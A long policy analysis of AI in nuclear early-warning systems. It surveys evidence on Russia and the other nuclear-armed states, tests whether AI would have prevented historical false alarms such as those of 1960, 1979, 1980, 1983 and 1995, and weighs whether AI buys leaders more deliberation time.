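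## What is known about Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, gives early warning a direct role in decisions on nuclear use because, according to Su and colleagues, its conditions for use include receiving data on ballistic missile launches. The quality of that data depends first on the satellites and radars. Outsiders can partly check their condition, but any AI that interprets the data is much harder to observe.

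### Russia's satellites and radars

In February 2015 Russia had no working warning satellites, according to Podvig's blog archive. It launched the first of its current Tundra series that November and has launched five more since. Two of the six have clearly drifted out of position, and analysts disagree about the other four.

Podvig concluded in December 2025 that perhaps one Russian early-warning satellite still worked, based on missing orbit corrections. One satellite had made its last known correction in March and another in July. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he sets out the evidence against that conclusion. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell had pointed out that the highest points of the four satellites' orbits had barely moved relative to the ground. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four had started shifting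 west at about the same time, around September 2025. Four satellites were unlikely to break down at once, so Tilley suspected a planned move, and he was still picking up normal radio activity. Podvig found this fairly convincing, although he thought the pattern of orbits did not look healthy. He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but his next early-warning post, in August 2026, covered radars instead.

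If all four satellites work, they can probably watch every potential launch area continuously, according to *Early warning*, an overview on Podvig's site. Reliable detection would probably require all ten that Russia plans. The satellites send their data to two command centres, one south of Moscow and one in the Far East, which process it and pass the results to a main centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow. Software for separating plumes from glare would most naturally run at the two command centres.

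The Tundra satellites look down at the Earth, so they also pick up clouds and reflected sunlight. Russian engineers therefore now face much the same sorting problem as the Americans. This gives them a good reason to try machine learning, but it is not evidence that they have.

The radar network is larger and in better condition. The same overview lists 15 operational early-warning radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus, but some of them may not be working. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), Podvig writes that a Ukrainian drone attack on 23 May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, and that nobody outside Russia knows whether they are working again. Three days later, an attack on the radar at Orsk was reported, but its results are unclear. It is also unclear whether an old Soviet radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, is still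 running or whether its replacement is finished.

If the radar facing a given direction is broken, no second sensor can confirm a missile track from satellite data there, however well an AI model analyzes that data.

AI may have helped damage the network. Su and colleagues write that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian warning radars, warning aircraft and bombers. They cite a news report about the June 2025 attack on bomber airfields, which is weaker evidence that AI guided the drones that hit Armavir a year earlier.

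### Automation and AI in Russian warning

Russian military writers use the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. In an article from about 2019 for the Russian International Affairs Council, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes the official encyclopaedia of Russia's missile forces, which counts missile guidance, decision support and "expert systems" as AI. An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as a set of rules, to new cases. By that definition, a Russian officer could truthfully say the warning system has used AI for years even if no part of it has ever learned from data.

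Stefanovich writes that such technologies are "used or planned for use" in several areas, including improving the missile warning system. It is unclear from this wording whether they are already used for warning. He says the main aims there are to assess threats and predict damage, so that commanders can understand an attack's scale, source and possible intentions, and quickly prepare a response. Most of this is attack assessment, which is the task with the fewest real examples to train on.

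The projects Stefanovich documents in detail are much more ordinary. One, from 2015, was a model for automating supplies to mobile missile units. Another, from 2018, was a neural network for predicting how much longer missile-system components would last, which its developers tested on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich also says that elements of AI already support management decisions about the nuclear forces, but these could be decisions about maintenance and supply as easily as about warning. He worries that officers could come to base their whole view of a situation on a machine's conclusions.

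*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Oleg Shakirov's survey of Russian writing for the European Leadership Network, gives the clearest public account of automation in Russian early warning. It quotes a passage in which radar equipment and command posts detected a launch, and staff then analysed the missile's flight parameters and made the final decision on whether the detection was valid. The staff were confirming that a launch had happened rather than judging whether it was an attack. The equipment could have detected the launch using fixed thresholds and equations of motion, without machine learning.

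Shakirov also found that Russian experts lack a common vocabulary for AI, which complicates discussion even among themselves. Military authors and international-relations scholars rarely draw on each other's work. A statement that the warning system uses "AI" may therefore mean different things in the two literatures.

Russia probably has the skills to build a track classifier. According to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Russian military rates its computer vision, sensor fusion and signal analysis at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. Level 6 usually means a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 a system proven in use. The military rates its language processing at only 1 to 3, so software that briefs leaders is further off. These ratings are the military's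 own and reflect a focus on drones and battlefield targeting, where data is plentiful. Russian engineers have far less data on missile launches seen from above, because Russia has had few satellites to record them and the satellite series is only 11 years old.

Some Russian specialists are unimpressed by AI. Alexander Nemchenko (2023) compared it to "Star Wars", President Reagan's planned missile shield, which he called a geopolitical bluff. His essay carries the names of a research centre at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and of Almaz-Antey, a leading maker of air-defence systems. The comparison is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, but it suggests that not everyone in the Russian defence industry is enthusiastic about AI.

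Podvig's overview mentions a software upgrade to the radar and command centre of Moscow's missile defence system, without any reference to AI. The radar also contributes to early warning, and this upgrade is the nearest thing to a documented change in the software. Perimeter, the Soviet-built back-up system for sending launch orders, is part of the response, so it is not evidence of AI in warning. Automation in Russian early warning is well documented. An independent expert says machine learning is an aim, but this counts as outside inference.

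### Britain and France

Britain's main contribution to missile warning is the radar at Fylingdales, run by the Royal Air Force. It reports to both the British and American governments and can track missiles heading for Britain or crossing the Atlantic towards North America. The first report of a distant launch would normally come from American satellites.

By the time a warning reaches an ally, software and crews have usually removed most of the false tracks. A British engineer who wanted to train a plume detector would need the original infrared images, including those with no missile in them. If Britain receives only finished reports, any AI that the Americans use also affects what Britain learns. A missile that an American filter had wrongly discarded would be missing from those reports, and British staff might not know that the filter existed. The radar at Fylingdales offers a partial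 check because it could still detect the missile once it rose above the horizon.

British official papers discuss AI mainly as a danger. Su and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, which warns of "machine-speed escalation", and a 2023 House of Lords report that considers whether AI could threaten second-strike forces. Neither describes a British programme for using AI to interpret launches. Britain has less need for such a programme than a state with missiles in silos, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and it can wait for an attack to be confirmed.

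France launched two small experimental satellites that began recording infrared images of the Earth in 2009. These images could supply the clutter examples for a classifier, though they come from a short trial with old sensors. In October 2025, France and Germany announced JEWEL, a joint project to develop warning satellites and ground radars. If they build it, France will for the first time have a steady supply of launch data that it partly controls. Until then, it depends on its allies and has the same problem with inherited filters as Britain.

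The French evidence on AI is also about principles. Su and colleagues quote a January 2025 opinion from the armed forces ministry's ethics committee, which calls for clear chains of responsibility whatever an AI system does. The opinion would apply to AI warning software, but it does not show that France has any. Like Britain, France keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no missile silos that an attack could destroy.

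### India and Pakistan

India has long-range radars for missile defence, and Su and colleagues cite reports that it has been negotiating with Russia for a much more powerful warning radar, which would cost about $4 billion and have a range of some 6,000 kilometres. They also note that India now stores some missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews keep nuclear warheads attached and fire sooner. Some analysts see these steps as preparation for launch on warning, although India promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Su and colleagues add that AI has not yet been directly linked to such efforts in any country, although "numerous" nuclear-armed states have explored using it in early warning.

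Indian officials say almost nothing about AI and nuclear weapons. According to Saalman, a 2018 defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare among the areas for AI but gave no details. A longer report in July 2022, from the department that oversees defence production, covers AI in command, surveillance, logistics and autonomous weapons but does not use the word "nuclear". Saalman also found that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject, though the interviews she cites date from 2018.

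This silence is hard to interpret because India's main public description of its nuclear command dates from 2003, and officials might say nothing about warning software whether or not they had it. Saalman's list of Indian AI projects includes ship management, facial recognition and "threat pattern evaluation". The last sounds closest to warning, but she groups it with predictive analytics, and nothing in the name ties it to missile launches. Retired officers and academics have offered advice on human oversight, which is evidence of a debate but doesn't show that India has a programme.

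Pakistan has little warning equipment that is publicly known. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this time pressure as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI.

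A rough calculation shows that faster software would not help much. A BrahMos travels at about one kilometre per second and can fly low enough for the Earth's curvature to hide it from distant ground radars. Over flat ground, a radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a missile flying at 15 metres from about 34 kilometres away, and one at 50 metres from about 48 kilometres. That gives 34 to 48 seconds of warning, close to the adviser's figure. If AI cut the processing time from five seconds to one, Pakistan would gain four seconds. An aircraft carrying a radar at 9,000 metres could in principle detect a missile flying at 50 metres from 420 kilometres away, or about seven minutes' flight. Neither radar could identify the type of warhead.

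AI did affect the information around that conflict. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread on social media with fake satellite pictures of destroyed airfields. Convincing fakes could mislead a government more easily about an attack if it lacks good sensors, because it has less data of its own to check them against and depends more on intelligence reports and the news.

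### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and it has published no clear position on AI in nuclear systems. Its missile warning equipment is among the most heavily used in the world. One system uses Israeli radars and American warning data to predict where an incoming missile or rocket will land, and sounds sirens in the areas at risk. The short-range Iron Dome defence also predicts where rockets will land, to avoid wasting interceptors on those that will fall on open ground.

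Much of this is rule-based automation, whatever its makers call it, because physics largely determines a rocket's path once its engine stops. Machine learning could help more with identifying the type of missile or separating a warhead from debris, and Israel has better data for that than almost anyone, partly from Iran's missile attacks in 2024. It is therefore plausible that Israel uses a trained classifier in missile warning, though this is an inference from outside.

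The same software could also track nuclear missiles, but its purpose is to send civilians to shelters and launch interceptors. Its reporting threshold can be low because a false siren causes only a few minutes of disruption. Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli AI systems that have drawn the most attention, instead generated targets for strikes in Gaza.

North Korea is the least documented case. In March 2025 its state media showed Kim Jong Un inspecting a radar aircraft and attack drones, and only the drones supposedly used AI. A radar aircraft can extend coverage of low-flying planes and cruise missiles, but it is no substitute for a satellite that detects ballistic missiles at launch. A 2022 law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if the leadership comes under attack, but it does not specify how North Korea would detect an attack.

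Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI contributes to early warning by finding patterns in sensor data faster and more thoroughly than people can. North Korea has no satellites or long-range radars to collect such data on an American ICBM in the first half of its flight, so most early-warning AI would have nothing to analyze.

A state without sensors could still use AI in two ways. It could buy commercial satellite photographs and use image recognition to look for signs of preparation, such as bombers gathering at a base. It could also use a language model to summarise news, intercepted messages and intelligence reports for its leaders. Both can run on ordinary computers and publicly available models. They could be riskier than the software that sorts radar tracks, because they deal with an enemy's intentions and the state has no independent way to confirm that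 an attack has begun.

### Testing the claim about all nine states

Nazir and Imtiaz make the much broader claim that systems "being built and deployed today across all nine nuclear-armed states" are faster, more confident and more opaque than the Soviet warning console that produced a false alarm in 1983, and are designed to shorten the time between detection and decision. The comparison with a warning console implies that they mean software for interpreting missile launches. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence department body, published their article in June 2026 with a note that the views are the authors' own.

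The article names no AI software used for early warning in any of the nine nuclear-armed states. For the United States, it cites a national AI plan that does not address nuclear command. Its evidence on Russia is about hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons, which could shorten warning time without any AI in the warning system. It describes North Korea's decision-making as almost entirely unknown, which casts doubt on any claim to know what the country has deployed. It does not mention Britain or France.

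Nazir and Imtiaz cite Saalman's survey as evidence that China uses AI in warship management and threat pattern evaluation, but her summary lists both uses under India, as they do later in their article. Their other Indian example is a targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent, which selected targets to strike rather than detected incoming missiles. Their account of Israel also concerns targeting, and their account of Pakistan mainly covers official calls for restraint.

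The table compares Nazir and Imtiaz's claim with the wider evidence. "None named" means that they identify no missile-warning programme that uses AI, though one may exist.

| State | Source of launch warning | AI for interpreting launches | Grade of evidence | Support for "built and deployed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own satellites and radars | False-track filter | Official statement | Built and tested; deployment unconfirmed |
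| China | Own satellites and radars | Research on recognising missiles | Technical publication | Research only |
| Russia | Own radars; satellites in uncertain condition | Aims that Stefanovich describes | Outside inference | Neither confirmed |
| Britain | Fylingdales radar; US satellites | None named | None | None, though it may receive data that US software has filtered |
| France | Allied data; joint project with Germany | None named | None | None |
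| India | Own radars; may buy a larger one | None named | None | None |
| Pakistan | Little known equipment | None named | None | None |
| Israel | Own radars; US data | Plausible in conventional missile warning | Outside inference | Neither confirmed |
| North Korea | Little known equipment | None named | None | None |

Only the American case comes close to fitting the claim, and even there the filter is meant to spare crews from false tracks, not to speed up a President's decision. Several of these states could be hiding programmes, most easily Russia, China and Israel, which have the sensors and the technical skill. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of evidence about Pakistan or North Korea, which seem to lack the sensors. It is probably true that all nine armed forces use or are developing AI for some military purpose, but this weaker claim is of little help in judging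 the risk of a mistaken nuclear warning.

Exaggerating rivals' use of AI could speed up adoption. Saltini (2023) argues in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* that hope of a strategic advantage and fear of falling behind might push the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France into a race to add AI to their nuclear command systems. A government that wrongly believes the other eight nuclear-armed states have already installed such software has more reason to cut short testing of its own.

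## Past false alarms and whether AI would have caught them

The main safety argument for AI in early warning is that better software would prevent false alarms or expose them sooner. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, describes this view, in which more accurate and timely warning could give leaders time to consider a response carefully. Five well-known false alarms can help test the argument. Declassified memos and a Senate investigation document the American ones from 1979 and 1980, but much of what outsiders know about the Soviet and Russian ones comes from interviews and later analysis.

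| Alarm | What the system reported | What went wrong | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, 5 October 1960 | A massive attack, 99.9 per cent certain | Software took echoes from the Moon for missiles | Unclear |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Test data reached the live display | Six to eight minutes |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Missile numbers that kept changing | A chip altered routine messages | Minutes to judge it false, perhaps half an hour to end the alert |
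| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Five missiles | Sunlight on clouds looked like rocket plumes | Probably under ten minutes |
| Russian radar, 25 January 1995 | One rocket on a suspicious path | Advance notice apparently never reached the radar crews | Probably under ten minutes |

### Echoes from the Moon and sunlight on clouds

The Greenland radar was meant to give commanders at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. In October 1960 it indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, 2015). *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on why NORAD did not believe it. The ellipses that should have marked the predicted targets were missing from the map, and the display of minutes to impact was blank. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was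 at the United Nations in New York, and NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, thought an attack very unlikely while he was there. Slemon also knew that the radar had been in service for only four days. A declassified history summarised in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) confirms that staff quickly recognised the mistake.

The radar was designed to cover 3,000 miles. The Moon is about 80 times that far away, so its echoes took more than two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent out more pulses. The software probably matched the echoes to those later pulses, which would have made the Moon look like several much closer objects.

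A classifier trained on the radar's own data would probably have failed too, because the radar had been running for only four days and would have recorded few moonrises, if any. Engineers could solve the problem without machine learning by having the software look up the Moon's position. A modern model might have flagged that the radar was reporting an attack without predicting any impacts, but a one-line rule would have done the same if someone had anticipated the case.

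The 1983 alarm is a better case for AI. Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a low angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that this normally reduced the risk of confusing clouds with missiles. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, however, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. The system reported launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the alarm was false.

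A model trained on decades of such images would probably have rejected all five reported missiles, since the bright spots did not move like rockets. But the Soviet system had become operational only the previous year, and Forden suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since then. A modern algorithm trained only on that year's images might have had no examples of such glare. Any new series of satellites also starts with few images, although engineers can now simulate many combinations of sun and cloud before launching them.

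According to Forden, the Soviet Union apparently dealt with the glare by adding satellites in geostationary orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of glare.

### Test data on a live display

In the 1979 false alarm, the sensors worked properly. According to the National Security Archive, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live system, which passed it to the other command centres, where screens showed 1,400 missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the pattern matched one officers had practised for, an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

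In a report attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officials recognised the error. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within 60 seconds their staff had noticed contradictions. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officials conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's assessment took eight minutes, although the test data ran for only three.

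Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. At least ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright says missile crews did and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's own reports, but he also wanted to reassure Carter.

An AI model for judging attacks might well have made this alarm worse. Its examples of an attack would have come from exercises and simulations, so a leaked exercise would have closely matched what it had learned to recognise, and a more realistic script would have scored higher. Software could have helped by making the officers' comparison faster, but this requires only a rule that raises an error if the display shows hundreds of missiles and working sensors have reported none.

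Even that rule fails if the simulated data enters at the sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two such cases from the following March. On 5 March, the computer at a new West Coast radar mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position, so the station transmitted test data as real. A program that checked NORAD's display against the incoming data would have found that they matched. Staff caught both errors immediately. NORAD had told everyone involved about the second test 72 hours in advance and kept a voice line open. A model would have needed that information too.

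Four months earlier, Brown had told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. But nobody had established exactly what went wrong in November. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The popular story that a technician loaded the wrong tape is too simple.

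NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer system for testing but was turned down for lack of money, according to the National Security Archive. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test facility away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the new facility should prevent another alarm of the same type.

### A faulty chip

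The fault in June 1980 was in the equipment that carried NORAD's results to other command posts. NORAD constantly sent those posts routine messages to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators who investigated the alarm (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

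At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Ending the alert took longer, and a barely legible NORAD timeline published by the National Security Archive appears to show the last conference closing at 2:57.

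A check on the sensors would have found nothing, since they were working properly. A monitor for the communications equipment might have caught the faulty chip, but the fault was intermittent. It returned on 6 June when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration, yet Brown later told Carter that the suspected circuit would not fail again when tested. A model that checked the messages themselves would have had a better chance of catching the error, because a missile count that jumps from two to zero to 200 is obviously strange.

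Ordinary software can do this job more simply. NORAD added a redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from each message and the receiver recalculates it to see whether the message changed on the way. This check misses an error if a chip alters a digit before the sender calculates the number, because the number will then match the wrong message. NORAD also added a program that traces each message through its preparation and compares the output with the input. It changed the line tests too, so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.

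Machine learning is more useful against faults that engineers have not anticipated. GAO expected false reports of launches to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". A model trained on normal message traffic could flag an exception that nobody had written a rule for. Someone would still have to decide whether the flagged messages came from a fault or an attack.

In the most famous story from these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was phoned in the middle of the night and told that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling the President when another call cancelled the warning. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, told the story in a memoir. The National Security Archive dated it to November 1979 in a 2012 account, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the later date better,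 because it contains only 2s and 0s.

### A real rocket and a harmless one

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. Forden writes that Russian radar technicians thought its flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched Trident missile fired to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

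A perfect launch detector would have confirmed this alarm, since there really was a rocket. It was the largest research rocket ever launched from the site, and software that identifies missile types might even have strengthened the alarm by mislabelling it as a Trident.

Norway had given notice of the launch. Matching such notices to radar tracks by time and place would have helped more than any improvement in detection, and a shared database could do that without AI. A language model might help find a notice that had gone to the wrong office. Officers would then have to decide whether to believe the notice, because an attacker could announce a research flight as cover.

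The rocket's path gave better evidence. It led away from Russia, and each new reading makes tracking software's estimate of the direction more certain. A similar alarm in March 1980 shows how quickly tracking can resolve one. Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the first estimate of where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The resulting conference ended after five minutes, once tracking showed that they would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, according to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive. A better prediction might have prevented or shortened the conference.

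Forden believes that Russia's satellites reassured Yeltsin by showing that no mass attack was under way. This is a reasonable inference, because the satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock and could rule out a launch of hundreds of missiles from Montana and the Dakotas. However, they could not show whether a single rocket off Norway was the start of an attack.

### Could a model have reasoned like Petrov?

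Petrov's best-known reason for dismissing the 1983 alarm was the small number of missiles. When people start a war, he said, "they don't start it with only five missiles". In other widely reported interviews, he mentioned that he distrusted the new satellite system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. All of these reasons come from Petrov's own recollections, years after the event.

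Developers could easily build the first reason into a model. Suppose they assume that only one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that 90 per cent of false alarms would also show five or fewer. A report of five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack by 90. If they assume instead that one attack in three would start that small, the same report would divide the odds by only 2.7. The result depends on a guess about the enemy's war plan, because launch data cannot show how an attack would begin.

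Petrov's rule also works badly in general. It would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake in 1983 if the glare had produced hundreds of false missiles. In 1995 the rule would have given the right answer for a bad reason, since Russian crews feared that an attack might begin with a single missile. Petrov applied the rule only once, but if a programmer built it into a warning system, an enemy who found out could open an attack with a few missiles and expect the system to dismiss them as a false alarm.

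Distrust of a new system is harder to build in. Good statistical software routinely gives less weight to a sensor with a short record. But a model installed along with new satellites would have as short a record as they did, and would have learned from their data. Whatever made its report wrong could also make its estimate of its reliability wrong. An officer who has seen the system fail in trials, or knows that its builders rushed it, has evidence from outside the data. Developers could give the model test reports and fault logs, but these would help only if somebody had recorded the problems honestly.

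The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. American ICBMs would have needed perhaps ten minutes or more to rise above the horizon of radars in the northern Soviet Union, so even in a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing in the first few minutes. A model could allow for this better than a tired officer by calculating when each missile should become visible to radar.

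A current language model could assemble all these arguments, and might think of others that Petrov missed. The difficulty is knowing in advance when to trust them. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that rule-based systems often do poorly in novel situations and that neural networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each of the five alarms was novel to the people or equipment that handled it.

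### The danger of dismissing a real attack

An officer who always assumed a false alarm would have been right in all five cases. The same assumption would have held across a much larger set of American cases. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Senior officers joined a higher-level conference four times in that period, and nobody had ever convened the final kind, which includes the President. Software trained to match those outcomes could learn to dismiss every detection.

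Hart and Goldwater raised the harder problem of whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. By the afternoon of 6 June 1980, anyone watching the screens had good reason to blame the same fault as three days earlier. A model that updated its estimates after each mistake would have reached the same conclusion. That inference is sensible as long as the faults are accidental, but an enemy who could cause false alarms could use a series of them to make the warning system discount a real attack.

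After the chip failed, Strategic Air Command's duty officer received new instructions. The officer had previously had to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, but would now, in most conditions, first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This check prevents needless alerts, but it also delays real ones, and bombers might have only minutes to escape missiles fired by a nearby submarine.

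Starting a bomber's engines is reversible and launching a missile is not, so a launch should require much stronger evidence. A model that hides doubtful alarms from the duty officer, instead of labelling them as doubtful, prevents reversible precautions as well as dangerous responses. A wrong dismissal would do the most harm in a state that relies on missiles in silos.

### The alarms that are missing from the record

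These five cases are a poor sample because people resolved all of them and all were later disclosed. The public did not learn of an alert on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, most of which are far less well known than the one caused by the Moon. Hart and Goldwater heard that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of these incidents before June 1980. Much less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about those in other nuclear-armed states. A list of alarms also leaves out any launch that a warning system missed.

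The record can't show how close any of these alarms came to war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Five years later a GAO official testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true if the official meant alerts and aircraft movements. Brzezinski's seven alarms and the four senior conferences of 1979 and 1980 make eleven cases with no nuclear launch. If the cases were independent, the upper limit on the launch risk, at 95 per cent confidence, would be 24 per cent per alarm. The true risk was probably far lower, since none of the four conferences led to the higher-level conference that includes the President, but the count alone doesn't prove it. Most of those alarms happened in fairly calm periods. Wright notes that low tension made officers sceptical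 in November 1979, and that relations became much worse within months.

The cause of a known false alarm may still be uncertain. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Two days later, the cause was still undetermined, according to Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979). Odom thought a falling Soviet space object looked less probable than before, and the software should have been able to tell one from a missile anyway. A year later, Hart and Goldwater listed the cause as a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. They may have had better information by then, but an engineer using the case as a training example would have to trust their explanation when labeling it.

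Running a current language model on the five alarms would also be a bad test because accounts of them are all over the internet. A model that correctly classifies the September 1983 warning of five missiles as false may be repeating the outcome from its training data. Developers would need new scenarios written by people who had no part in training the model, with some real attacks included among the false alarms.

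## Whether AI gives leaders better judgement or more time

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to do more than prevent false alarms. They also hope that it will give leaders better information and more time to consider it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Warning sensors produce more data than people can read.
2. AI can process this data faster and more accurately than people can.
3. Leaders will spend the time saved on deliberation.
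4. Leaders with more time and better information are less likely to launch by mistake.

The amount of data is growing, and the Pentagon's planned satellites will add more. But computers have long turned raw readings into tracks, and a President hears only a few sentences. The growth matters most in a large attack, when hundreds of tracks could appear at once. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for more than 35 years on Patriot and other US Army air-defence systems, warns in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that such an attack could overwhelm people who try to control every step of a defence.

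Whether AI is more accurate depends on the task. It can probably tell missiles from glare more accurately than older software, but nobody knows how often either people or AI would misjudge an attack. The possible gain in speed is easier to estimate.

### A time budget

In Blair's schedule, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess satellite data and state how confident they are in the warning. Suppose AI cut this to one minute, which is optimistic because people would still have to check the result. Staff then need five minutes to alert the President and connect the advisers. AI would save little of that time, most of which presumably goes on reaching people and setting up secure lines. The briefing takes another minute.

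The table applies these figures to a missile from Russian territory and to one with a 10-minute flight, which might come from a submarine very close to the coast or from a neighbouring country.

| Minutes after launch | 30-minute flight | 30-minute flight with AI | 10-minute flight | 10-minute flight with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning teams report | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Conference is ready | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
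| Briefing ends | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Deadline for launch on warning | 17 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to deliberate | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | None | None |

On the longer flight, AI gives the President two extra minutes, an increase of almost 30 per cent. But those minutes come early, when only the satellites have detected anything. The radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, so the President has two to seven minutes to consider radar data before the deadline, with or without AI. The President could still use the extra time to question the warning teams or telephone another capital.

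On the shorter flight, AI makes no difference to launch on warning. The first American ICBMs leave their silos about five minutes after the President stops deliberating, so the President would have to decide by minute 5 for any to escape. Even with AI, the briefing ends three minutes after that deadline. A government could meet it only by shortening the conference or deciding in advance, and both would reduce human deliberation.

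If AI detected launch preparations a day early, as Correll hopes, leaders would gain hours instead of minutes. However, SIPRI points out that a state may see striking first as its best option if it believes a nuclear attack is imminent. Earlier warning could therefore lead leaders to decide sooner whether to strike, based on preparations that might turn out to be an exercise.

### What happens to the time saved

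Leaders might not use the extra minutes to deliberate. Recent experience with AI in conventional war suggests that armed forces use faster analysis to act faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify targets. During the war against Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. This helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

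That comparison is limited because commanders bought Maven to speed up attacks, whereas a President who receives a missile warning has good reason to use every available minute. The warheads' arrival time sets the deadline, and finishing the assessment early does not change it. The risk is greater if planners write procedures that rely on the faster assessment, for example by setting an earlier deadline so that more missiles can leave their silos.

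Rivals may also assume that the United States will use the time AI saves to act faster. The Chinese researchers who wrote of a 90-second American decision assumed this. A state that expects its enemy to decide faster may shorten its own procedures in response, so software that gave one President two more minutes could leave another country's leader with less time.

### One score for two sensors

Better information should reduce mistakes, but software that combines sensor readings into one figure can hide what a leader most needs to know, which is that the sensors disagree. Suppose an infrared reading is 100 times as likely if there is a missile as if there is only clutter. A radar that should have detected the missile by now has no echo, which is 20 times as likely if there is no missile. Fusion software that multiplies the two likelihood ratios will raise the odds of a missile fivefold.

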